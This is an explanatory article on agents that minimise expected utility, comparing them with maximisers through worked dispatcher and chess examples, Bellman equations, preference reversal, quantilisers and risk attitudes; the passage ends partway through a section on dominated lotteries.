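# Agents that minimise utility: how they behave and how they compare with maximisers

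## What is a utility minimiser?

A utility minimiser is an agent that chooses the option with the lowest expected value of a given utility function. Its counterpart, the expected utility maximiser, chooses the option with the highest. Economists and game theorists commonly use maximisers to model decision-makers. Minimisers appear in theorems about decision-making as the opposite extreme from rational choice, and a few programmers have built them as chess programs that play to lose.

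An agent that minimises a function U makes the same choices as an agent that maximises −U, so mathematically minimising and maximising differ only by a sign. Whether there is any further difference depends on what the numbers represent, and people often confuse at least two meanings of the word "utility".

### Outcomes, options and expected utility

Take a dispatcher with one parcel to send. The parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost. These are the outcomes. A utility function, written U, is a rule that gives every outcome a number, and here the numbers are

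U(on time) = 10, U(late) = 5, U(lost) = 0.

The dispatcher cannot simply pick an outcome. What she picks is an option, and the options available on one occasion make up her option set, or menu. Suppose there are three. A van will get the parcel there late, for certain. A motorbike courier has a 60% chance of delivering on time and a 40% chance of losing the parcel. Or she can write the wrong address on the label, in which case the parcel is certainly lost. The motorbike is a lottery, meaning an option that leads to several outcomes with known probabilities. (A sure thing counts as a lottery too, with a probability of 1 on one outcome.)

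To compare lotteries, decision theorists average the utilities of the outcomes, weighting each by its probability. For a lottery L that gives outcome o with probability p(o), the expected utility is

EU(L) = Σ p(o) × U(o).

The van comes to 5, the motorbike to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the wrong address to 0. With M for the menu, the two choice rules are:

- Maximiser: choose an L in M such that EU(L) ≥ EU(L′) for every L′ in M.
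- Minimiser: choose an L in M such that EU(L) ≤ EU(L′) for every L′ in M.

So a maximising dispatcher sends the motorbike and a minimising one writes the wrong address. If two options tie, either will do. The minimiser chooses the option with the lowest utility even when none is disastrous. If it can send only the van or the motorbike, it sends the van, because the van's utility is 5 and the motorbike's is 6.

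Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define the minimiser this way and call its choices "anti-optimal" or "anti-rational". They use the same three numbers for three endings of a simplified game of Pac-Man. When the two pieces of fruit are worth 10 and 5 and death by ghost is worth 0, the minimiser steers into the ghost.

The spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order. With "late" at 5, halfway up the scale, both kinds of agent are indifferent between a late parcel and a coin toss between on time and lost. Reversing this reasoning gives a way to measure utility from preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In its example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she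 is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale.

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we add 100 to every utility, so that the parcel's outcomes score 110, 105 and 100, neither dispatcher's choices change. A minimiser picks the available option with the lowest utility rather than trying to reach zero, so it would take an option worth −1,000 if there were one.

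### Two meanings of "utility"

In much of economic theory, utility is a number that represents a person's preferences and nothing else. Under the definition the philosopher John Broome gives in *Lessons from economics*, one thing has greater utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it. Her preferences therefore "maximize utility, by the definition of utility".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the conditions in plain words. The agent can compare any two lotteries; its preferences never run in a circle; small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals; and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

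The dispatcher who always writes the wrong address, and who takes the van over the motorbike when those are the only choices, can still satisfy all four conditions. If she does, the theorem gives her a utility function with "lost" at the top and "on time" at the bottom, and she maximises it. In this sense of the word, no consistent agent minimises its utility, because "utility" means whatever its choices increase. This description reveals little about how the agent works. A comment on Arbital's *Expected utility agent* warns against going from "can be viewed as" a maximiser to "is" one, because the agent may contain nothing that resembles a maximiser and need not store the function.

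In the other sense, utility measures something defined independently of the agent's choices. The oldest candidate is welfare. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, says that until the early twentieth century utility was widely understood as a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure and absence of pain, and that many writers still use the word for a person's well-being. The textbook reserves "utility" for whatever motivates the agent, but allows that the same formal methods can be applied to other scales, such as a moral theory's ranking of outcomes or the value of a company to its shareholders. A score that a designer specifies for a machine is also utility in this sense.

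"This agent minimises utility" becomes a claim that could be true or false once something other than the agent's choices fixes the numbers. It means that the agent heads for the bad end of that scale. Suppose the 10, 5 and 0 are what the customer would say the three outcomes are worth to him. Then the wrong-address dispatcher minimises the customer's utility, and she can consistently also be said to maximise the function that summarises her own choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a soldier who intentionally chooses a painful death to save her comrades. If none of her other options would have been worse for her, she has minimised her own welfare on that occasion while doing what she most wanted.

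The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement about which option is better, which explains a choice but is distinct from it. If so, an agent can judge one option best and pick another, and we can at least describe an agent that always picks the option it judges worst. Whether such an agent makes sense is a question about rationality, and it is much harder to answer than whether a dispatcher can work against a customer.

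Chess gives a clearer example of an independent standard, because the rules define winning regardless of how any player behaves. The chess site Lichess hosts a program called WorstFish, which uses the strong engine Stockfish 14 to find the worst move it can. It evaluates each legal move for a tenth of a second, or less when its clock is short, and the challenge for human players is to lose to it.

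It is a slightly impure minimiser, though, because Stockfish's score for a move is based on good play from both sides afterwards. The lowest-scoring move is therefore the worst one for a player who will then start trying to win. Minimising over the whole game would mean looking for ways to force the opponent to deliver checkmate. In a forum thread on a similar program, *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, one contributor suggested that a program built to solve checkmate problems might do this better.

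### Maximin, costs, chance and incompetence

Several other kinds of agent get mistaken for minimisers, sometimes only because the word "minimum" appears in their description.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Formally, the agent picks the L that maximises the minimum of U(o), where o ranges over the outcomes L could lead to. In the parcel example, a maximin agent picks the van because its worst case is 5, while the motorbike and the wrong address both have a worst case of 0. The minimiser also picks the van, but only if the wrong address is unavailable, so a very cautious agent and a destructive one can look alike when judged by a single choice.

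The minimum in maximin is taken over what the world might do to the agent, and the agent chooses the action whose worst case is best. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (2015) describes the problem as a contest between a controller that tries to keep a cost low and an antagonist that tries to raise it. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) places maximin at the end of a scale of caution. A mildly cautious agent values an option somewhat less when its results are more variable, and an agent at the extreme acts as if the environment were a perfectly rational adversary. The agent maximises over its own actions at every point on that scale.

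Engineers and statisticians often minimise quantities, but almost never utility. Suppose the dispatcher assigns a cost of 0 to a parcel that arrives on time, 5 to a late one and 10 to a lost one, so that each cost is 10 minus the old utility. The expected costs are then 5 for the van, 4 for the motorbike and 10 for the wrong address. A dispatcher who minimises expected cost sends the motorbike, just as the utility maximiser did.

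Some fields state their problems in terms of minimisation. In statistics, the quantity to minimise is the loss, which *Variational Bayes Inference in Digital Receivers* (2018) describes as negative utility and credits to Abraham Wald's work of 1949. *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2021) treats minimising expected loss and maximising expected utility as the same principle. In a standard problem in control theory, the engineering of systems that must hold to a target, every deviation from the target and every large correction adds to a total cost. The aim is to find the policy (the rule for what to do in each situation) with the smallest total. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the aim is to find the policy with the largest total reward. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, relate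 the two with the equation J = −V, where J is the expected total cost and V the expected total reward. The glossary in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) translates "reward of a stage" as "(Opposite of) Cost of a stage".

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that translating between rewards and costs is safe whenever the overall cost is linear in the costs of the individual steps, which covers plain totals, discounted totals and long-run averages. They still prefer costs, because costs in engineering usually stand for something physical, such as time or energy, whereas designers tend to invent rewards and then adjust them until the robot does what they want. This bears on the two meanings of utility. The more someone retunes a score to fit a machine's behaviour, the closer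 the score comes to merely summarising that behaviour, and the less it means to say that the machine minimises it.

A utility minimiser lowers a number whose high values someone has defined as good. A cost minimiser also lowers a number, but one whose low values someone has already defined as good, so a "min" in a formula isn't enough to identify a utility minimiser.

A minimiser also differs from an agent that chooses at random. A dispatcher who rolls a die to pick among the three options gets an average expected utility of (5 + 6 + 0) / 3, or about 3.7, while the minimiser gets 0. Her behaviour also doesn't depend on U, whereas swapping the utilities of the outcomes can change which option the minimiser chooses.

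Chess shows the difference between playing at random and playing to lose. A forum discussion, *chess elo of random play*, puts a program that moves at random at roughly 477 on the Elo scale of playing strength, measured against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. Such a program loses to a decent player because of that player's skill. The thread on losing engines describes a version of the engine Andscacs whose developer inverted its evaluation so that it always played the worst move. A user who tried it could not even get a draw, because the engine always lost. Losing that reliably requires a strong engine's knowledge of which moves are good.

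Many realistic models of choice are partly random and partly goal-directed, and the agents they describe also behave very differently from a minimiser. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0. At their noise setting, the agent picks the best outcome 99.3% of the time, the middle one 0.7% of the time, and the worst about once in 22,000 choices.

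The remaining case is an agent that tries to do well and fails. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns that function into behaviour. The paper's "greedy" planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its "anti-greedy" planner takes the one with the lowest. An incompetent agent has a planner that tries to get a high reward but fails. Its mistakes need not be random. People err systematically through bias, forgetfulness or false beliefs, and can make the same bad choice repeatedly.

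This agent differs from a minimiser in how it responds to better information. Suppose the dispatcher can send only the van, worth 5, or the motorbike, worth 6 because it has a 60% chance of arriving on time. She wrongly believes that the chance is 40%, which would make the motorbike worth 4. If she is trying to do well, she sends the van and gets one unit less than she could have. A minimiser with the same false belief sends the motorbike and gets one unit more than it would have with the van, which by its own rule is an equally large mistake. If both learn the true chance, the well-meaning dispatcher switches to the motorbike and the minimiser switches to the van.

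## When is minimising a utility function the same as maximising its negation?

Minimising U is equivalent to maximising −U for single choices, for lotteries and, with some care, for decisions spread over time. However, the worst option under U may be harder or easier to find than the best one, and either may not exist.

### Single choices and lotteries

The proof rests on one fact about numbers: a ≤ b exactly when −a ≥ −b. Suppose option m has the lowest utility on a menu M, so that U(m) ≤ U(x) for every x in M. Then −U(m) ≥ −U(x) for every x in M, and m has the highest value of −U. The argument also runs backwards, so an option is lowest under U if and only if it is highest under −U. The two values differ only in sign:

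min U(x) = −max (−U(x)).

For lotteries we also need to know what negation does to an average. Expectation is linear, so a factor of −1 on every outcome comes out in front of the sum:

Σ p(o) × (−U(o)) = −Σ p(o) × U(o) = −EU(L).

Under −U, the dispatcher's van is worth −5, the motorbike −6 and the wrong address 0. A maximiser of −U therefore picks the wrong address, as does a minimiser of U. If that option is unavailable, both pick the van. Rules that do not simply average over outcomes, such as maximin, need a separate check.

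Turner and Tadepalli use the equivalence to shorten their proofs. If a theorem holds for maximisers of every utility function, it also holds for minimisers, because −U is one of those functions.

### Decisions over time

An agent that acts repeatedly has to weigh what it gets now against the situations it will face later. Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that state s′ follows. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Write W(s) for the lowest expected total that any policy can achieve from state s. W satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, in its minimising form:

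W(s) = min over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′) }.

In words, the lowest total from here is the reward for one action plus the discounted lowest total from wherever that action leads, with the action chosen to make the sum as small as possible. Multiplying both sides by −1 turns the minimum into a maximum:

−W(s) = max over a of { −R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) (−W(s′)) }.

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for a maximiser whose reward is −R, with −W in place of the maximiser's best value. −W equals that best value if the equation has only one solution. Suppose it had two, and the largest gap between them in any state was d. We assume that rewards stay within fixed limits, so d is finite. Substituting the two solutions into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd. But substituting a solution gives the same solution back, so d ≤ γd, and since γ is below 1, d must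 be 0. The lowest value under R is therefore minus the highest value under −R, and the same action is optimal in both equations.

Suppose the dispatcher has a new customer. If she loses his parcel today, the reward is 0 and he never comes back. If she delivers it on time, the reward is 10 and tomorrow he gives her a valuable parcel, which she can deliver for a reward of 20 or lose for a reward of −100. Let γ be 0.9. For a minimiser, losing today's parcel is worth 0 and delivering it is worth 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −80, so the minimiser delivers it on time. A maximiser of −R compares 0 with −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80 and does the same.

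The sign has to change at every step. A dispatcher who picks the worst option today but assumes good service tomorrow would value delivering the first parcel on time at 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 and losing it at 0, so she would lose it. She would then never receive the valuable parcel. WorstFish has the same flaw in chess.

Engineers routinely use the minimising form. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) defines the value of a state as the lowest expected future cost that a controller can achieve from it. If someone gave a program that minimises this value a customer's rewards in place of costs, it would compute a utility minimiser's policy with no other change.

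Georgiev and colleagues' result about linear costs doesn't depend on discounting. If the overall cost ℒ is a linear function of the sequence of stepwise costs h, then ℒ(−h) = −ℒ(h), and the argument for single choices applies unchanged.

Without linearity, negating the value of each step can give a different agent from negating the final score. Suppose a dispatcher's score is the value of her best day. Plan A has days worth 10 and 0, and plan B has two days worth 5. The plans score 10 and 5, so a minimiser picks B. If each day's value is negated before the best day is chosen, plan A scores 0 and plan B scores −5, so a maximiser picks A. If the final scores are negated instead, they become −10 and −5, and a maximiser picks B, as the minimiser does.

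### Reversing a preference order

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem approaches the same question through an agent's preferences, from which it derives a utility function u. Here A ≼ B means that the agent likes B at least as much as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries that contains every mixture of its members. In that setting, an agent's preferences meet four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if the agent maximises expected utility.

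Now reverse the order. Let A ≼* B mean B ≼ A, so that everything the first agent likes more, the second likes less. All four conditions survive:

- Completeness requires A ≼ B or B ≼ A for every pair. Reversal swaps the two halves of that statement and leaves it true.
- Transitivity: if A ≼* B and B ≼* C, then C ≼ B and B ≼ A. The original order gives C ≼ A, which means A ≼* C.
- Continuity: whenever B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Reversal keeps B between them, and indifference reads the same in both directions, so the same mixture works.
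- Independence: if A ≼* B, then B ≼ A. Mixing both with a third lottery C in the same proportion keeps the mixture containing B no better than the one containing A. In the reversed order, the mixture containing B is then at least as good.

So the theorem also applies to the reversed agent, and −u is a utility function for it. Some textbooks add a condition that an agent should prefer a larger chance of the better of two outcomes. A minimiser meets this condition too, because "better" here means "preferred by this agent".

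Reversal cannot repair inconsistent preferences, as the Allais paradox shows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If they maximised expected utility, the first preference would require

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

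and the second would require the opposite inequality. Reversing both preferences reverses both inequalities, and they still contradict each other. Someone with Allais preferences is neither a maximiser nor a minimiser of the expected value of any function.

The theorem assumes known probabilities, which a real dispatcher rarely has. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences meet a longer list of conditions acts as if it had both a utility function and a probability function for its beliefs. Reversing such an agent's preferences changes the utility function to −u and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The reversed dispatcher agrees with her colleague about how likely the motorbike is to crash, and disagrees only about whether that risk counts against sending it.

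### Why U and −U describe different maximisers

If a utility function u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, so does every positive affine transformation of u, a × u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any constant. Each expected utility changes from EU to a × EU + b, so their order stays the same. By the theorem, no other function represents these preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's holiday example, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, or, after multiplying by 4 and adding 1, 1, 4 and 5.

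Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. If we multiply the first set of numbers by −4 and add 5, we get 5 for Amsterdam, 2 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. A maximiser of these numbers wants to go to Amsterdam. It is still indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, since 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2.

A maximiser of U and a maximiser of −U are therefore different agents, and they agree only on menus where every option has the same expected utility. An agent is defined by its utility function together with its rule, which is either to maximise or to minimise. Changing either the function's sign or the rule gives the opposite agent, while changing both gives back the original agent. An observer can therefore explain the same behaviour as maximising U or as minimising −U.

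It may seem that any function that puts the outcomes in reverse order could replace −U. The reciprocal 1/U is the obvious candidate, since among positive numbers a smaller U means a larger 1/U. It works for sure outcomes but fails for lotteries. To avoid dividing by zero, add 1 to the dispatcher's utilities, which become 11 for on time, 6 for late and 1 for lost. The van is now worth 6 and the motorbike 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7, so if these are the only options, the minimiser still sends the van. The reciprocals tell a different story:

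- Van: 1/6, or about 0.17.
- Motorbike: 0.6 × 1/11 + 0.4 × 1/1, or about 0.45.

A maximiser of 1/U sends the motorbike. Taking the reciprocal magnifies differences between low utilities, so a 40% chance of losing the parcel counts for far more than under −U.

The maximiser's choice also depends on which constant we add to U, though adding a constant should never change an agent's choices. If we add 100 to the original utilities instead of 1, the van scores about 0.00952 and the motorbike about 0.00945, so the maximiser of 1/U chooses the van again. With negative utilities, taking the reciprocal can fail to reverse the order even of sure outcomes. The reciprocals of 5 and −5 are 0.2 and −0.2, so 5 still ranks above −5.

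The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about changes that preserve order. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but lifts the second average to 5, above the first. When the options include lotteries, the only functions that reverse every choice are −U and its positive affine transformations, such as the parcel costs of 10 − U.

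### Rules that optimise only partly

Many models of choice use expected utility without always selecting the option with the highest or lowest value. Negating the utility function works for these too, provided that we also reverse everything in the choice rule that depends on the utility scale.

The noise setting in the Boltzmann rule is a temperature T, which makes each option's probability proportional to exp(EU/T). Replacing U with −U gives exp(−EU/T), which is the same as exp(EU/(−T)). So the minimising version is the original rule with a negative temperature. For the dispatcher's three options the probabilities are:

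| Temperature | Motorbike (6) | Van (5) | Wrong address (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| T = −1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 99.1% |

The noise is equally strong in both rows, but the minimiser picks the worst option far more reliably than the maximiser picks the best. The two best options are only one unit apart, so they are easy to confuse, while the worst is five units below the next worst. If there were one excellent option and several bad ones with similar utilities, the maximiser would be more reliable.

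As T grows very large, whether positive or negative, the probabilities approach one third each. The range of behaviour is easier to see in terms of 1/T, which runs from large positive values (a near-perfect maximiser) through 0 (a random chooser) to large negative values (a near-perfect minimiser). The Boltzmann rule also depends on the units of utility. Multiplying U by 10 has the same effect as dividing T by 10, so only adding a constant leaves the probabilities unchanged.

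In Turner and Tadepalli's definition, a satisficer chooses at random among the options whose expected utility is at least some threshold t. With t = 3, the satisficing dispatcher chooses the van or the motorbike with equal probability. If we negate U but forget to change the threshold, the three options are worth −5, −6 and 0, and none of them reaches 3. With t = 0, the mistake is harder to notice. The original dispatcher accepts all three options because none is worth less than 0. After negation, only the wrong address reaches 0, so the dispatcher always chooses the option that minimises U.

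The threshold is a point on the utility scale, so it has to be negated along with the utilities. The correct condition is −EU ≥ −t, which is equivalent to EU ≤ t. With t = 3 this agent accepts only the wrong address, and with t = 5 it also accepts the van.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer design for AI systems, sets no fixed threshold. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, sorts them by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. Negating U reverses the order, so the top fraction becomes the bottom fraction, but the base distribution doesn't change because it doesn't depend on U.

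Suppose human dispatchers send the van 60% of the time and the motorbike 39%, and accidentally write the wrong address the other 1%. A quantiliser that uses the top 10% always sends the motorbike. The reversed one uses the bottom 10%, which consists of all the wrong addresses (1%) and some of the van deliveries (9%). It writes the wrong address one time in ten and otherwise sends the van, whereas a full minimiser would write the wrong address every time.

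This restraint comes from a bound that Taylor proved. On average, a quantiliser that uses the top 10% of actions does at most 10 times as much harm as the base distribution, because picking from a tenth of the distribution makes any one action at most 10 times as likely. This is true whichever end of the list the tenth comes from, so the bound also holds for the reversed quantiliser. But the bound gives weak protection if the choice recurs. Over 20 parcels, the reversed quantiliser has an 88% chance of misaddressing at least one, compared with 18% for the humans. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games.

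Satisficers have no such limit. MIRI mentions the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to get a good enough result. By the same logic, an agent that accepts any result at or below a threshold might build a minimiser.

### When there is a worst option but no best one

A finite menu always has at least one worst option and at least one best, but an infinite menu may lack one or both. Suppose the dispatcher can charge any whole number of pounds from 0 upwards, and U is the fee. A minimiser charges nothing, but a maximiser has no best choice because there is always a higher fee.

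A lower bound on U doesn't guarantee a worst option. If the options are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on without end, all are worth more than 0, but none is the worst because there is always another worth less. Minimising U is still equivalent to maximising −U, because whenever U has no worst option on a menu, −U has no best one.

When deviations from a target and the corrections to them both add to a total cost, that cost can be minimised but not maximised. In the version that Vernade and colleagues describe, the linear-quadratic regulator, both costs grow with the square. In the simplest case, a correction a changes the distance from the target from s to s + a, and each step costs s² + a². The policy with the lowest total cost corrects about 0.618 of the distance at every step, and its total cost from a starting distance of 1 is about 1.618. An agent trying to maximise the cost would have no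 optimal policy unless someone capped the corrections, because a larger correction could always raise the total.

Totals can also grow without limit because the agent never finishes. Georgiev and colleagues give an example with six cells in a row, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at cell 0, and each move from cell x adds x + 1 to its total. The smallest possible total for reaching cell 5 is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. But the robot can also push against the wall at cell 0 forever, adding 1 each time, so no single route has the largest total. Every route that never ends has an infinite total, so totals can't rank these routes against each other.

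Discounting makes the totals finite, but it can also change which policy has the lowest total cost. With a discount factor of 0.5, the total cost is about 3.56 for going to cell 5 and 2 for staying at the wall, so the cost minimiser never leaves the wall.

Some people in online discussions of AI argue that disutility cannot fall below zero, so an agent that minimises it can stop when it gets there. They argue that a utility maximiser can never stop, because utility has no upper limit, and that this is part of what makes it dangerous.

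An agent that minimises disutility, where higher disutility is worse, maximises the negation of that disutility. If disutility can't fall below 0, its negation is a utility function that can't rise above 0. The agent has a stopping point because of this limit, not because it minimises. A maximiser whose utility can't exceed 10 also has a stopping point, while a minimiser whose disutility can keep falling without limit has none. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as stated above, the set of outcomes is finite, so every utility function on it has both a highest and a lowest value.

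Even when disutility cannot go below zero, an uncertain agent may never get its expected disutility down to zero. Suppose a lost parcel has disutility 1 and any other result 0, and each safety check halves a 40% risk of loss. The expected disutility is 0.2 after one check and 0.1 after two, and no number of checks brings it to 0. If checks add no disutility, the agent always has a reason to make one more. If each check adds 0.01, the agent stops after five, because a sixth would add 0.01 and reduce the expected disutility from loss by only about 0.006.

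The argument holds for agents that can reach the limit with certainty and without incurring disutility on the way. Even then, the rule implies only that no option can improve on the current state. Stopping has an expected disutility of 0, but the agent may take any other option that also does.

### When finding the worst option is hard

Minimising U is the same problem as maximising −U, so the two are equally hard. Maximising U is a different problem from minimising it, and one can be easy while the other is practically impossible. Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if such a method for it would give such methods for a huge family of other problems, including many for which nobody has found one.

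Finding the shortest route between two points on a road map is easy, but finding the longest route that never visits a junction twice is NP-hard. This is because, on a map with n junctions, a route of n − 1 roads would have to pass through every junction exactly once, and deciding whether such a route exists is already a well-known hard problem.

Making every road length negative turns the longest route into the shortest. This works on maps without loops, and project planners use it to find the longest chain of dependent tasks, which determines how long a project will take. On a map with loops, however, each loop has a negative length, so a program looking for the shortest route can keep going round the loop and lower its total each time. Forbidding repeat visits prevents this but brings back the original difficulty.

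Negation can also rule out a good algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, requires that no step has a negative length. An agent looking for the longest route can't flip the signs and use it, because positive lengths would become negative. On one of their test mazes, Georgiev and colleagues found that a version of Dijkstra's algorithm was about 135 times faster than the fastest version of Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method.

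Dividing a network shows the same asymmetry. It is easy to split a computer network into two groups while cutting as few cables as possible, but NP-hard to do so while cutting as many as possible. In a ring of four computers, the minimum is two cables and the maximum is four, reached by putting neighbours in opposite groups. If cables can have negative weights, changing every sign turns one problem into the other, so the fewest-cables problem is easy only because all its weights are positive.

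The shape of the function matters too. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, and an agent can reach its lowest point by always going downhill. Its highest point within a box lies at one of the corners, and a box in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ of them. The network problem is a case of this. Give each computer i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1, and for every cable between computers i and j add up

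(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / 4.

The sum is convex, and setting all the numbers equal gives its minimum of 0. Its maximum occurs at a corner, where every number is −1 or 1. There, each cable contributes 1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise. Maximising the sum therefore means finding the split that cuts the most cables.

Some problems are equally hard for a minimiser and a maximiser. When an agent has a modest number of states and actions, discounts the future and can revisit states, a program can solve the Bellman equation equally fast with "min" or "max" in it. In other problems, either agent can have the easier task. The minimiser has it when U is the number of cables cut, and the maximiser has it when U is minus the length of a route without repeats.

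When an exact answer is too hard to compute, programmers often settle for an approximate one with a guarantee, such as a value at most twice the minimum. These guarantees do not carry over when the objective is negated. Suppose a town wants a camera on at least one end of every road, using as few cameras as possible. A simple method is to pick a road with no camera at either end, put one at each end, and repeat. Any solution needs at least one camera from each of these pairs, so the method never uses more than twice the minimum.

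Suppose someone wants as many junctions as possible to be free of cameras, while the town still covers every road. This is the same objective with its sign reversed and a constant added. Take 100 junctions joined in pairs by 50 separate roads. The best plan uses 50 cameras and leaves 50 junctions free. The simple method uses 100 cameras, which is within its guarantee, and leaves no junctions free. A guarantee that limited the difference from the best plan would have carried over, because a plan with at most three cameras too many leaves at most three fewer junctions free than the best plan does.

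## How does a minimiser choose between lotteries?

Suppose an agent can end the day with £100 for certain, or toss a coin and end it with either £50 or £150. The toss also leaves £100 on average, so the choice depends on the agent's attitude to risk. For an agent that cares only about expected utility, that attitude comes from the shape of U. A minimiser and a maximiser of the same U have opposite attitudes to risk.

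### Sure sums and gambles

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a person's wealth is its logarithm, so that each extra pound adds less than the one before. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, presents this as an answer to a common observation: most people would rather have 100 for certain than an even chance of 50 or 150. With U = ln(wealth), the two options come to:

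- Sure £100: ln 100 ≈ 4.605
- Coin toss: ½ ln 50 + ½ ln 150 ≈ 4.461

The maximiser keeps the £100 and the minimiser tosses the coin.

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure sum with the same utility as the lottery. Here it is the c that solves

ln c = ½ ln 50 + ½ ln 150 = ½ ln 7,500,

so c = √7,500, or about £86.60. Both agents are indifferent between that sum and the toss. If the sure sum is £90, the maximiser takes it and the minimiser tosses. If it is £80, the maximiser tosses and the minimiser takes the £80.

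An ordinary gambler, who likes both money and risk, would want more than £100 to give up the toss. The minimiser gives it up only for less than £86.60. It is still behaving like a gambler, because it prefers low sums and will take a sure one only if it is at least £13.40 below the toss's average.

By Jensen's inequality, if U is concave, meaning that it flattens out as wealth rises, the average utility of a lottery is never more than the utility of its average. Given a choice between a lottery and its average for certain, a maximiser of a strictly concave U therefore takes the sure sum and a minimiser takes the lottery. If U is a straight line, both are indifferent between the two, and they compare lotteries by their averages alone, with the maximiser taking the higher and the minimiser the lower. If U is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as wealth rises, the maximiser takes the lottery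 and the minimiser takes the sure sum. For example, if U is wealth squared, a fair coin toss for £50 or £150 is worth as much as a sure £111.80, so the minimiser prefers a sure £100.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), economists often define risk aversion as a dislike of mean-preserving spreads, which move a lottery's outcomes further apart without changing the average. The logarithmic minimiser prefers such spreads. An even chance of £10 or £190 is worth only £43.59 to both the maximiser and the minimiser, so the minimiser prefers it to an even chance of £50 or £150.

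The preference becomes extreme near zero, because the logarithm falls without limit. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the agent with nothing has an expected utility of minus infinity, even if every other outcome leaves it with £1 billion. The minimiser would choose that lottery over a certain penny. For large sums, Bernoulli's logarithm rises slowly, which reduces the effect of a small chance of a huge prize on a maximiser's choices. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives £2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The average prize is infinite, but a logarithmic maximiser with no other money values the game at £4.

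A minimiser of utility can also end up richer than a maximiser. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares a sure £100 with a lottery that offers a 20% chance of £1,000 and otherwise nothing. For an agent with U(£0) = 0, U(£100) = 1 and U(£1,000) = 4, the lottery's expected utility is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the utility of the sure £100. The minimiser therefore takes the lottery, which pays £200 on average, while the maximiser takes the £100.

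The same point holds for larger sums, by a theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a maximiser with a concave U would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor it was. Rabin proved that it must then turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* uses the result against expected utility theory, since hardly anyone is that cautious. A minimiser of the same U accepts the small bet at every level of wealth, so it must also accept the large one. It wants the 50% chance of losing $1,000 enough to accept a 50% chance of gaining a billion dollars, which it counts as the bad outcome.

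### Dominated lotteries

For some pairs of lotteries the shape of U makes no difference. Suppose the dispatcher can send her parcel with Asha or with Ben. As before, the parcel is worth 10 if it arrives on time, 5 if late and 0 if lost.

| Courier | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Ben | 40% | 30% | 30% |

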